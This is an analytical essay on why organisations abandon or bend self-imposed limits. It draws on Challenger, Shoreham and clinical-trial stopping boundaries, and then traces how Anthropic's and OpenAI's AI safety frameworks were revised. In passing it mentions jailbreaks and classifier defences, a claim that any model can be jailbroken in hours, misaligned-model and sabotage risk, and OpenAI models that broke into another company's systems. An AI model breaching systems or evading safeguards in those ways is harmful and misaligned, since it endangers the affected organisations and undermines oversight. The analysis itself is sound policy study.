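Venture capital firms, which invest in young companies, tend to avoid ending unsuccessful investments, even though they seem well protected against such escalation. They usually provide money in rounds, so a company gets nothing more unless its investors actively decide to continue. They are also experienced, face competition and profit from choosing well. Guler (2007), in *Throwing good money after bad*, looked to politics within firms and pressures from outside them to explain this reluctance.

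According to a summary of Guler's study in the newsletter Thought Sparks, the expected return on an investment fell from one round to the next, and so did the chance that investors would end it for poor performance. The suggested reasons include office politics, reluctance to admit defeat, sunk costs and a wish to look good in front of colleagues.

Part of this pattern could be harmless. Companies that survive several rounds are usually safer and more expensive to invest in, which would lower both the expected return and the number of terminations. Even a falling return may be high enough to justify another round.

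Guler's companion study, *An Empirical Examination of Management of Real Options* (2007), found that differences between venture firms, such as their experience in an industry and their distance from a company, helped explain how they treated unsuccessful companies but not successful ones. Guler concluded that signs of failure are harder to interpret than signs of success.

Staged funding sets dates for investors to decide whether to continue, but it does not specify which results should make them stop. A lab that schedules a safety review every few months has the same problem unless it also says in advance which findings would halt the project.

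### A nuclear plant without a limit

The Long Island Lighting Company first expected its Shoreham nuclear plant, in New York, to cost $75 million. It cost more than $5 billion, and the company gave it up in 1989 without ever running it commercially. Ross and Staw (1993), in *Organizational Escalation and Exit*, studied the case because almost all earlier research on escalation had been about individuals.

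Shoreham ended up costing more than 65 times its first estimate of $75 million. That estimate was a forecast, not a rule for when to stop. A company that exceeds a forecast can make a new one, and the more it has spent, the more it has to write off if it stops.

The company finally withdrew under an agreement with New York State that let it recover much of the cost from electricity customers, so it no longer had to bear the whole loss itself. A lab that pauses alone has no such arrangement, which may lead it to keep going even if its managers agree that the project is in trouble.

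### How NASA waived its own limits

Before the Challenger accident, NASA had limits and a formal procedure for setting them aside. The space shuttle broke apart soon after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed to stop hot gas from escaping through a joint in one of its booster rockets.

Since December 1982, NASA had classed the O-rings as "Criticality 1", meaning that their failure could destroy the shuttle and they had no back-up. In July 1985, engineers found that a primary seal had failed on an earlier flight and that the second seal was damaged. NASA then placed a constraint on all later launches. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reported that Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, had imposed such constraints and regularly waived them.

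The sociologist Diane Vaughan at first thought this and similar decisions broke the rules. In a passage in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, she describes choosing the three most controversial ones for close study. She found that the apparent violations were "completely in accordance with NASA rules". Members of the commission had thought "waiving" a requirement meant ignoring it, but at NASA a waiver was an official procedure.

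Vaughan called what she found at NASA the "normalization of deviance". The first time an O-ring eroded, engineers tested it and thought they understood the cause. The next flight went well. When erosion happened again, the second seal held, so NASA accepted that erosion too. In an interview for Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*, she said officials had "continually expanded the bounds of acceptable risk". They judged new damage by what they had already accepted, so the standard loosened without anyone deciding to abandon it.

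By the night before the Challenger launch, engineers who wanted to stop it had to show that flying was unsafe. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that they warned about the cold but did not have enough data to persuade managers. A rule that required managers to show that the seals were safe in such cold would have stopped the launch on the same evidence.

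The Argentine officers kept bad news to themselves, but NASA's engineers reported the erosion and its managers formally reviewed it. Honest reporting did not protect the limit, because the people responsible for keeping the shuttle flying could grant an exception and treat it as a precedent. Mulloy would have had to delay his own programme to enforce the constraint. But Vaughan argues that these decisions required no selfish motive, since each seemed reasonable to the people involved.

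### Outside boards in clinical trials

Medical researchers have gone further in separating the people who judge a limit from those who want to continue. In many trials, a board of outside experts examines the results as they come in. It can recommend stopping the trial if the treatment is harmful, if it clearly works, or if the trial is unlikely to show that it works, which researchers call futility.

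*Data Monitoring in Clinical Trials*, a book of case studies, explains that the voting members of a trial's data monitoring board usually have no part in running or paying for the trial. They may have to recommend something that the investigators or the sponsor, often a drug company, would rather avoid. Eckstein's *Assessing the legal duty to use or disclose interim data* says the board is usually the only group that can compare the treatments' results before the trial ends or crosses a stopping boundary. The sponsor therefore cannot argue with a disappointing trend as it develops.

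The people planning a trial must agree its boundaries before anyone looks at the data, according to a guide in Applied Clinical Trials. The boundaries also limit the risk that repeated testing will produce a false positive. If a treatment has no effect and researchers test it once at the usual 5 per cent level, they have a 5 per cent chance of wrongly finding a difference. If they test it five times as the data accumulate, and stop as soon as a result seems significant, that chance rises to about 14 per cent.

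A common solution, the O'Brien–Fleming boundary, requires much stronger evidence at the start. Let z be the difference between treatments divided by its standard error, K the planned number of equally spaced looks and k the number of the current look. The trial crosses the boundary when:

- |z| > C × √(K/k)

The constant C keeps the overall chance of a false finding at 5 per cent. With five looks, C is about 2.04, so the boundary falls from 4.56 at the first look to 3.23, 2.63, 2.28 and finally 2.04. A single test would need only 1.96.

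Loan officers who resubmitted an application until it passed also gave themselves several chances to get the answer they wanted. Planners of clinical trials remove most of that advantage by fixing how many times they will check the results and requiring stronger evidence when they plan more checks. A lab could do the same by deciding beforehand how often it will run a test.

Trial monitoring boards use judgement when applying their stopping boundaries. The British AML12 trial compared five courses of chemotherapy with four in people with acute myeloid leukaemia. Analyses of the first 340 and 480 patients showed large and highly significant survival benefits from the fifth course. According to another article in Applied Clinical Trials, the board thought the benefits were too large to be believable and recommended continuing the trial. By the end of the trial, the benefit had disappeared.

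Following a rule to the letter can also be a mistake. The board for two trials of aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug made by Biogen, had very rigid futility rules. Wittes (2022), in *Interim Boundaries or Guidelines*, points out that the rules pooled the results of both trials, which together met the definition of futility even though one was showing benefit and the other harm. Biogen stopped both in 2019 and later said fuller data from one of them showed a benefit. Wittes thinks futility boundaries should not be binding, because a board may have a good reason to continue.

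A trial can also become futile without any evidence about the treatment. Ellenberg and Shaw, in *Early Termination of Clinical Trials for Futility*, give the example of ACTIV-4b, which tested drugs against blood clots in people with Covid-19. So few participants had the events the trial was counting that it could not compare the drugs properly. Anthropic's quick biology tests reached a similar point, where they could no longer show whether a model was dangerous, but few safety frameworks plan for this.

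Even these boards only advise, and the sponsor decides whether to end the trial. But overruling independent experts who have seen the data is harder for a sponsor to defend than its own favourable reading of the results.

### Who judges the limit

The cases differ in who decides whether a limit has been reached and in what that person would lose by reporting it.

| Case | Who judges | What that person loses by reporting | What happened |
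|---|---|---|---|
| Bank loans | The officer managing the loan | Control of the loan, and future responsibilities | Some officers withheld bad ratings |
| Venture capital | The investors already backing the company | Standing among colleagues | Terminations became rarer as returns fell |
| Shoreham | The company building the plant, with no fixed limit | The money it had already spent | It continued until the state agreed to a deal |
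| Challenger | The manager of the booster project | Time on his own programme | He repeatedly waived the constraint |
| Clinical trials | An outside board | Little, whatever it recommends | Boards applied boundaries, sometimes overriding them |

Limits seem to hold best when the person judging whether to enforce them has little to lose by doing so. This also helps explain why discretion caused so much trouble at NASA but was useful in the leukaemia trial. The NASA project manager and the trial's board could both depart from a rule, but only the manager would have delayed his own work by enforcing it.

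Trial boards and NASA's managers differed in the evidence they had as well as in their incentives. A trial board counts events such as deaths, and medicine has long experience of deciding how much evidence is enough. NASA's managers were trying to interpret damage they did not fully understand. An outside board would have faced the same uncertainty, though it might have been less willing to treat earlier exceptions as a standard.

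A lab that declares its own thresholds is more like the bank or NASA than a clinical trial, even if it lets outside assessors check some of its work. Its staff often know more about the model than anyone else, and the company bears the cost of a halt.

### Cases that researchers chose because they failed

Shoreham and Challenger are well known because they ended badly, and the wider literature has the same bias. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Cutting Your Losses* draws on more than 40 IT projects, all of which had escalated. When it appeared, researchers had published only about a dozen studies of de-escalation, and just a handful of those examined real projects.

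Studying only accidents can make waiving a safety limit look more dangerous than it is. Suppose 1,000 organisations waive a limit and 10 of them have an accident, while another 1,000 keep to it and 5 have an accident. Two-thirds of the 15 accidents followed a waiver, but 99 per cent of the organisations that granted one had no accident. Waivers doubled the risk, from 0.5 to 1 per cent, but calculating that requires knowing how many organisations waived the limit and how many kept to it.

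Shoreham and Challenger were selected because they ended in disaster, so they can show how a limit fails but not how often. Vaughan's conclusion is more convincing than her choice of cases might suggest, because she picked the decisions that looked most like misconduct and still found that people had followed the rules. The bank studies and Guler's research are better evidence of what usually happens, since they cover ordinary decisions rather than known disasters.

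The trial examples have a selection problem too. The leukaemia and Alzheimer's trials became well known because something surprising happened, whereas a board that stops a harmful trial at the right moment may attract little attention. Research on AI labs is likely to miss successful limits in the same way, because outsiders can see a model a lab released or a promise it rewrote, but may never hear about a model it abandoned.

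## Did Anthropic's policy help it change course or hold it back?

Anthropic has revised its Responsible Scaling Policy eight times since September 2023 and has published every version. Holden Karnofsky, who led the largest revision, has also written at length about working under the earlier rules. This probably makes the policy the best-documented case of an AI lab operating under limits it set for itself.

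The policy pushed Anthropic to build stronger safeguards while it was able to build them. When the next requirements looked impossible to meet without a long pause, people at the company had a reason to conclude that no model had triggered them. Anthropic then dropped the pause commitment before any model had tested it.

### How the promise changed

The escape clause in the first version covered only an "extreme emergency", and the footnote that Williams and Freund quote gives the example of "a clearly bad actor" scaling recklessly. A competitor only somewhat less careful than Anthropic would not have qualified.

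In version 2.0, released in October 2024, Anthropic said it might lower its safeguards if another developer, even an ordinary competitor, passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent measures. It would then invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the main commitment in firm terms, as a promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels".

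Until Version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic started from demanding safeguards that it could relax if rivals lagged behind. It now starts from more modest ones and will strengthen them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic still recommends the demanding safeguards for the whole industry, but its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) states that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

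| Versions | Promise to pause | How competitors affect the rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Pause if safety work falls behind | Anthropic may relax its rules in an "extreme emergency" |
| 2.0 to 2.2 (October 2024 to May 2025) | No training or release without adequate safeguards | Anthropic may relax its rules if a rival passes a threshold without equivalent safeguards |
| 3.0 to 3.4 (February to July 2026) | None | Anthropic adopts the strictest safeguards only if rivals do or if it has a clear lead |

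The revisions since February 2026 have been smaller. In April, after readers asked for clarification, Anthropic added that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. Later that month it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, the power to request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and to approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 was still current when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December.

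Anthropic had also loosened a rule after the policy's first year. A review in October 2024 found that it had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests had also lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, which can make a model look safer than it is. The company disclosed these lapses, judged that they had posed minimal risk, and lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six so staff would not have to rush. Anthropic was open about these failures, but its remedy made the deadline easier to meet.

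### A footnote in May 2025

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote about which thieves its level 3 security had to stop. The footnote had explicitly excluded only insiders who were both highly sophisticated and compromised by a state, and the amendment extended the exclusion to insiders who were either. The security therefore no longer had to stop an expert employee who tried to steal a model without any government's help.

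Anthropic called this a minor revision. The change narrowed the standard just before Anthropic had to meet it. Later that month, the company activated the level 3 safeguards for the first time.

Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, recalls that people disagreed about what the standard meant. Some believed that even skilled technical staff with authorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, should be unable to steal them. He thinks this was unrealistic in the time available. Others did not think the standard covered sophisticated insiders, and he thinks Anthropic probably met this less ambitious version even without its most prominent security measure. The new footnote adopted the more lenient reading.

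If the strict reading had stood, Anthropic would have had to hold back a model, break its policy or change the policy. Changing the footnote allowed development to continue. This change would count as escalation in releasing models only if Anthropic had evidence that they were too dangerous to release without security against its own experts, and there is no public sign that it did. Anthropic also was not relying on a safeguard it knew to be broken, since it openly conceded in the amendment that the security was not meant to stop these insiders.

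The amendment's timing makes it harder to see as a sensible correction of a rule that required too much, though it could be one. The traders at the online broker also moved their limits as the price came close. If Anthropic had made the same change a year earlier, when no model needed level 3 security, it would have been much easier to believe that the company was fixing a drafting mistake. This episode most resembles moving a limit to avoid its consequences, though a single footnote is weak evidence of a habit.

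### Acting before the danger was proved

The activation itself suggests the opposite. According to Karnofsky, by May 2025 Anthropic felt it could no longer make a good enough case that its models posed little risk of helping novices make chemical or biological weapons. It activated the safeguards without proof that the risk was high, and more than nine months later, after a well-resourced randomised trial, it still lacked compelling evidence of high risk.

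Anthropic added protection because it had no proof that its models were safe. A lab looking for a way round its own rule could have waited for proof that its models were dangerous, and would still have been waiting. NASA's managers had reasoned that way when they took the lack of proof that the O-rings would fail as a reason to launch. Anthropic's decision is the best evidence in the policy's history that a limit set in advance made the company act sooner.

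Level 3 of the policy required Anthropic to make its models resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving help it should refuse. Karnofsky credits the policy with most of the work on this. Researchers prioritized Constitutional Classifiers, separate AI systems that screen what users ask and what the model answers, largely because of pressure from the policy.

Building the classifiers was only part of the job. Engineers had to fit them into Anthropic's products and keep them cheap to run. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and make sure companies selling Claude on other platforms used the same protections. Many of these people had other priorities and their own views about what was dangerous. Karnofsky thinks that without a public goal, only some teams would have taken the work seriously,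 and the protection would have been weak.

Publishing an explanation also discouraged Anthropic from weakening its safeguards later. The company wrote a report for its board and the public on why it believed it met the level 3 standard. Karnofsky says that when staff later proposed weakening a classifier or granting an exemption, someone would often point out that the company would have to explain the change in the next update. The same wish to look consistent that made managers in the acquisition experiment persist with a bad purchase helped to protect a safeguard here.

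Karnofsky is unsure whether blocking these uses deserved so much effort. One commenter on his post doubted that the effort had achieved much. The commenter estimated that anyone could still jailbreak any model with about ten hours' work, which would barely delay someone building a biological weapon, but had spent only about five hours on the question and admitted that there might have been progress they hadn't seen.

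There is firmer evidence that the safeguards fell short. According to a blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed earlier, and it raised its past estimate of chemical and biological risk as a result. Relying on a safeguard without knowing it is faulty is not escalation, but a company that has announced a safeguard may assume that it is working.

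The policy's effect on security was more mixed. It led Anthropic to hire more security staff and concentrate on protecting model weights, especially by limiting how much data could leave its systems at once, so that a thief could not quickly copy a model. Karnofsky considers that limit a reasonable bet but worries that it drew attention away from "unsexy" security work, the many small improvements that would protect against many kinds of attack. He takes some responsibility because he himself emphasised the theft of weights. A precommitment can steer people towards whatever its writers named, which may not be the best use of their time three years later.

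When Anthropic announced version 3.0, it said it had been able to add the level 3 safeguards at reasonable cost. It could therefore activate them and keep selling its models. The episode shows that the company was willing to pay for safeguards, but it is little evidence of whether the company would have stopped selling its models if it had been unable to provide the safeguards.

### Pressure to find that nothing had changed

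The next requirements would have tested that. They applied to models that could help a moderately resourced state develop weapons of mass destruction, or that could dramatically speed up AI research. Anthropic had never fully defined the safeguards they required, but people generally took them to include protecting model weights from state-backed attackers. Its leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching these abilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the protection ready by then without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be similar.

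The urgency of the work on level 3 disappeared. Staff could try long-shot projects that would probably waste a great deal of effort, or improve security gradually and hope that the requirements would not apply soon. Karnofsky concluded that a commitment motivates people when it is ambitious but achievable. As an analogy, he says he would run five kilometres faster if he were trying to beat his personal record than if he were trying to beat the world record.

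The policy also began to affect how the company judged its models. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed either threshold, it would have had to slow down or pause, which could have been extremely damaging to the company and, in Karnofsky's view, of little benefit to the public. He describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant abilities and that safeguards were on track. He says he felt this pressure himself, though he does not think the company made any unreasonable judgments. The loan officers who kept their borrowers' ratings high were in a similar position.

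For example, on 10 February 2026, in the last weeks of the old policy, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold at which AI can do the work of an entry-level researcher. But it said that confidently ruling the threshold out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals of their own.

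Anthropic supplemented its judgement with an earlier promise to publish a report on sabotage risk for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. As in May 2025, the company took a feasible precaution while leaving the official finding open. Two weeks later, it abolished the threshold in version 3.0 of the policy.

### The grey zone

Karnofsky's main argument for the change is about what he calls the "grey zone", where a company cannot show that risk is low but also cannot convince others that it is high. For example, a company might accept a risk of catastrophe of up to 1 in 1,000 and have evidence compatible with anything from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. The company could not call the model safe, because the risk might exceed its limit, but a sceptic could still point to the low end of the range and call the model harmless.

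Better tests would narrow the range, but Anthropic's experience with biology suggests that stronger models may arrive before the tests are finished. A lab could then spend years in the grey zone, unable to show that the risk is either low or high. It would have to halt throughout if its rule requires proof of low risk to continue, but might never halt if its rule requires proof of high risk to stop.

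The people who designed these policies had not expected this. Karnofsky quotes METR's original proposal, which he had worked on. Under it, a company that used its escape clause would openly declare that its scaling was no longer safe and that its models posed an immediate risk of catastrophe. He now thinks it was a mistake to imagine that models would cross a single threshold early enough to prevent serious danger but late enough for a warning to persuade governments to act.

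From this he argues that pausing alone in the grey zone would achieve little. The logic is easier to see with invented numbers. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a new kind of model is dangerous, and that it would then do 2,000 units of harm. Let s be the share of that harm that one company can prevent by acting alone, and C the cost of acting. Acting alone is worthwhile when:

- 0.1 × 2,000 × s > C, or 200 × s > C

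If rivals will soon release similar models, s might be only 0.2, which makes the benefit 40. That justifies safeguards that cost 10, but not a pause that costs 100. If the pause led everyone else to stop too, s would be close to 1 and the benefit close to 200, which would justify the cost to the company that paused first.

Much of the argument about version 3.0 is about how others would interpret a unilateral pause. Supporters of a pause commitment think a leading company would send a powerful warning by halting its own work. Karnofsky expects that, without convincing evidence of danger, a pause would make Anthropic "look deluded and over-alarmist" and help its competitors raise money and recruit staff. He allows that a unilateral pause might be right in some future circumstances, and says he has a private document describing them, but he does not trust himself to turn them into a rule.

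The same reasoning applies to lighter safeguards, since someone Claude refuses to help can try another company's model. These safeguards passed Anthropic's test because they were less of a burden, not because acting alone worked any better. This helps explain why Anthropic added safeguards under uncertainty in 2025 but gave up its promise to pause under the same uncertainty in 2026.

### How far to trust Karnofsky

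Karnofsky is an interested party. He works for Anthropic, is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, and had been pressing for the change since February 2025. Anthropic was about to sell shares, so it also had an obvious interest in removing a promise that might stop its business.

His account of the pressure is still valuable because few employees would volunteer that their company had strong reasons to misjudge its own products. The admission casts some doubt on every assessment Anthropic made under the old rules. But it was also his best argument for abolishing those rules, so it partly served his interest.

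His assurance that nobody made an unreasonable decision deserves less weight. Like the optimists in the valve experiment, someone who felt the pressure at Anthropic is a poor judge of whether it had an effect.

Outside reviewers can check some of this. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined Anthropic's February 2026 argument that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR did not think Anthropic's report adequately supported that conclusion. This doesn't mean METR thought the risk was high, but it suggests Anthropic was more confident than its published evidence allowed.

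Karnofsky's career is also some evidence against the theory of self-justification. He helped invent these policies in 2023, so if the theory were right, he should have been among the last to give them up. Instead he led the effort to replace them and said he would have proposed something far less ambitious if he had known how hard they would be to revise. He could change course without much embarrassment because he had always seen the original as a first draft.

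Karnofsky complains that others inside and outside the company treated the policy as a "sacred cow" and regarded any loosening as dishonourable. By his account, the old rules were distorting Anthropic's planning and risk assessment every day, yet changing them took a year. If he is right about the harm, that year is the clearest sign in this history of escalation of commitment to the policy itself, in which a public promise made people slower to abandon a rule that no longer worked.

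There are more ordinary explanations for the year it took. Version 3.0 was a complete rewrite that introduced two new kinds of public document, and a large company can easily need a year to agree on that. Some resistance to change is also desirable, because others can't rely much on a promise that a company can drop in a week. Karnofsky wants some resistance too, though less than there was.

### The case against version 3.0

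The critics' first complaint is that people believed Anthropic would keep its word. The commenter who doubted the jailbreak defences said employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to a mast, like Odysseus before he heard the Sirens. He had been asking them about what he saw as an earlier understanding that Anthropic would not advance AI capabilities. Employees disputed that any such promise existed and said he should hold the company to the policy, which was an explicit commitment.

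Some of them also told him that Anthropic aimed to withstand state-backed hackers and was ready to pause if it couldn't. He replied that this level of security was unachievable and that the company would change the requirement before it had to meet it. Employees told him to defer to people with more expertise in security. When version 3.0 appeared, his prediction had come true, and Karnofsky gave much the same reason for the change.

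Other critics said that people had made career decisions based on the pause commitment. These people had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, but not to remove the if-then structure that gave the policy its purpose. The critics argued that a commitment is not a promise if the company can rewrite it whenever keeping it becomes unattractive, and that Anthropic should have said so in 2023.

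Karnofsky accepts part of this. He says it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic had bound itself to pause, and that the company was responsible for that. But he maintains that a voluntary pause was never a main purpose of these policies. He had hoped they would make companies hurry to build safeguards and give governments tested practices to turn into law. He had also written about escape clauses from the beginning, and says he has seen few specific examples of who promised what to whom. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher whose past remarks the critics quoted, replied that he had been describing what the policy clearly said at the time, not claiming that it would never change.

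Both sides can be right about the history. The policy's text always allowed revision, as a careful reader could have known. But many people evidently relied on what employees told them instead, and a company benefits from that trust whether or not its written policy allows changes.

The second complaint concerns timing, and the company's own documents support it. Anthropic justifies version 3.0 by the danger of pausing while less careful developers carry on, but adds that "this situation has not yet arisen". Its leaders thought the relevant thresholds might be less than two years away. So the company removed the pause commitment when there was a real chance it would have to honour it, and before anyone could see whether it would do so.

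Karnofsky replies that a company that waited until the last moment, or kept the promise and then used the escape clause, would teach its competitors that companies drop commitments as soon as they become inconvenient. Running two plans at once, one built around achievable goals and the other around requirements nobody expected to meet, would also have confused the staff who had to carry them out. He also thought the last moment might come fairly soon.

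This is a good reason to change an unworkable promise early, but it doesn't explain why nothing in Anthropic's replacement could stop a release. If the prospect of a pause gave the company's own assessors a reason to overlook risks, it could have kept the pause and had outsiders do the assessments. Karnofsky says outside review is too new and too risky for that. A reviewer with access to secret information could reach an unfair verdict that the company would struggle to rebut in public, and many qualified people have social or financial ties to its staff. These are real obstacles, though the review of monitoring boards in medicine suggests they can be overcome.

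Dropping the commitment left the level 3 safeguards in place and was not in itself an escalation in releasing models. But it removed a restraint that the company itself had found too burdensome, and that would have applied to its later decisions.

### GovAI's mixed verdict

Williams and Freund reacted rather negatively at first but became more positive as they studied the details. They accepted Anthropic's point that one company cannot control the risk from an entire industry. They also welcomed the new risk reports, which cover models used only inside the company as well as those it sells, and which explain why Anthropic has decided to go ahead. No other leading developer did this in a structured way at the time.

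Their remaining worry is that a report is easier to ignore than a broken promise. If Anthropic had released a model without the safeguards it had promised, it would have faced public scrutiny and perhaps intervention by regulators. A pause would have credibly signaled that it considered the danger serious. They doubt that a report conceding unacceptable risk while defending a release would have either effect. They also fear that other developers will cite Anthropic's example to justify weakening their own promises without adopting its reports.

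They thought Anthropic could have kept more firm commitments with little downside, such as minimum spending on its safety goals or a rule that the board must approve the release of models above a certain ability. They also argued that if acting alone puts any company at too great a disadvantage, then by its own reasoning Anthropic should press harder for regulation. Their overall verdict depends on how the company carries out the policy and how its competitors respond.

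Some evidence supports Karnofsky's view that achievable goals can drive work without the threat of a pause. Anthropic's new policy includes a roadmap of non-binding public goals for safety. One was to build an internal method of finding jailbreaks at least as good as the combined efforts of the outsiders Anthropic pays to report them. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that Anthropic completed this on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. But Anthropic chose the goal, was moderately confident from the start that it would succeed, and judged the result itself.

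### Are assessments more honest without the threat of a pause?

Karnofsky predicted that honest risk reports would be easier to write once a bad finding no longer carried drastic consequences. The threshold for AI-assisted research offers a rough test of this prediction. Anthropic considers the threshold met if, among other conditions, AI appears to be doubling the pace of progress. In version 3.4's example, ordinary progress multiplies a measure of effective scale by 9 in a year, so doubling the pace would multiply it by 81 (9 × 9).

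In August 2026 Anthropic reported that its leading indicators showed an acceleration by a factor of less than two. According to Zinner, METR calculated from the company's private figures that the factor was 1.97. In the same example, that would multiply effective scale by about 76. METR thought the public version of the report understated the acceleration, though most of the METR and Anthropic researchers who worked on the question leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by mid-July.

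Ajeya Cotra went further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), concluding from METR's public report and the wording of the policy that the threshold had already been crossed. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, and she wrote in a personal capacity.

So even with no pause at stake, Anthropic read the evidence as more reassuring than some outsiders did. It had also changed what it compared progress with. In version 3.0, this was the period from 2018 to 2024. By version 3.4, the comparison included the fastest sustained progress Anthropic had seen without much help from AI, which is probably a harder standard to exceed.

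Zinner also compared three drafts of the filing in which Anthropic declared the threshold met. On 26 October the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later it added that this had already happened. In the third draft, on 10 November, it made the declaration and deleted a statement that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

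Karnofsky had hoped that companies would admit uncomfortable things once doing so no longer forced them to stop, and this is roughly what happened. But companies that mislead investors can face lawsuits, and METR had published its disagreement five days earlier. Either could have led Anthropic to be just as candid under the old policy. The case shows only that Anthropic was willing to declare a threshold when doing so didn't require it to stop.

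### Slowing down without a promise

In August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, Anthropic said that a pause on its most capable models would not be required if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report. In that report, Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models (those that pursue goals their developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low". Days after Anthropic's statement, OpenAI paused some of its own work.

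In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic's report conceded versions of his criticisms at several points without changing its conclusions. This is reasonable if the weaknesses are small, but many concessions together are a warning sign. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from automated research was low at the time, so continuing was not clearly escalation. But the claim that no pause was required means less than it would have a year earlier, because since February the policy had not required a pause at any level of ability.

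Within a month, the company's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that events of the past few months had convinced him that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models, so that work on preventing harm could keep up. In November he announced that Anthropic had responded by delaying its next model six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Amodei said the company would extend it if necessary. Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training any model that advanced the frontier before using it in research to improve later models.

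In *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Eadicicco (2026) reports that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep pace with development.

Anthropic had a pause commitment for 29 months and never announced a pause under it. Nine months after giving up the commitment, the company voluntarily delayed training and held back releases. This counts against the view that only a binding promise would make it slow down. It also weakens the argument that it is futile for one company to slow down alone, since Amodei described six weeks as "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

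The comparison does not show that dropping the promise caused the delay. Models had become much more capable by November, and under the old policy Anthropic might have had to halt for longer, or might have insisted that no threshold had been crossed. A voluntary delay is also easier to begin than a pause under the old rules, because Anthropic can end it at any time. Anthropic has not published a test that its security must pass before training resumes, so outsiders cannot tell whether six weeks was enough.

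## What did OpenAI do when a model reached its highest threshold?

Anthropic dropped its pause commitment before any model had triggered it. OpenAI still had its own in August 2026, when it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was preparing to release, had reached the most dangerous level in its safety framework. Over the next 25 days, the company stopped some of its work, strengthened its safeguards, confirmed that Astra had reached that level and judged it safe enough to release.

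This is probably the closest anyone has come to testing whether a lab will keep a promise to halt. The result is hard to interpret because other OpenAI models had broken into another company's systems in July, which was reason enough to slow down even without the promise.

### The rule of December 2023

Under its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI tracked four kinds of danger: cyberattacks, persuasion, autonomous models, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each one it rated a model's risk as low, medium, high or critical, once without safeguards and once with them. It would release a model only if the rating with safeguards was medium or lower, and develop it further only if that rating was high or lower.

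OpenAI could keep developing a model with critical abilities if its safeguards brought the remaining risk down to high, and it promised to have those safeguards ready by the time a model reached the critical level. It exempted work that made a model safer from this condition and described pausing as a "last resort".

OpenAI also described a hypothetical case much like Astra's, in which staff forecast that a new model will reach the critical level for cyberattacks within six months. The company stops training the model until safeguards are in place. Outside auditors, if OpenAI can find qualified ones, confirm that the safeguards work before the model reaches that level.

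### What changed in April 2025

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced the four levels with two thresholds, High and Critical, and moved persuasion to other policies. A model that reached High needed safeguards before release, and one that reached Critical also needed them during development. If a model reached Critical, OpenAI would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

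OpenAI had promised to stop, but it had not written the standard it would have to meet to start again. It gave examples of safeguards only for High models, and said it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical.

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical ability in cyberattacks | The model can find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects", or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from a general instruction | The model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, or meets the same second test as before |
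| When development may continue | When safeguards bring the risk down to high | When OpenAI has specified a Critical standard and its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| Outside checks | Independent auditors review test results and safeguards | Outsiders run tests when OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and testers are available |
| Less careful rivals | No provision | OpenAI may adjust its requirements |

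The change in the first row made the rule stricter. A model able to break into many critical systems, but not into every kind of software, would not have met the first test in 2023 but would have met it in 2025. The changes in the other rows gave OpenAI more room for judgement.

A critique on the website AI Lab Watch, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, called the new version better structured and much better on the dangers of models used inside the company. But it concluded that the framework wasn't "much of a commitment", because OpenAI did not say how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked.

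Both versions left the final decision to the chief executive or someone the chief executive chose. The company's leaders appointed senior staff to a Safety Advisory Group, which made recommendations, but the leaders could act without the group. The board could reverse the leaders' decision.

### If a rival is less careful

The escape clause in the last row of the table lets OpenAI lower its requirements for a kind of danger if another developer releases a High or Critical system of that kind without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

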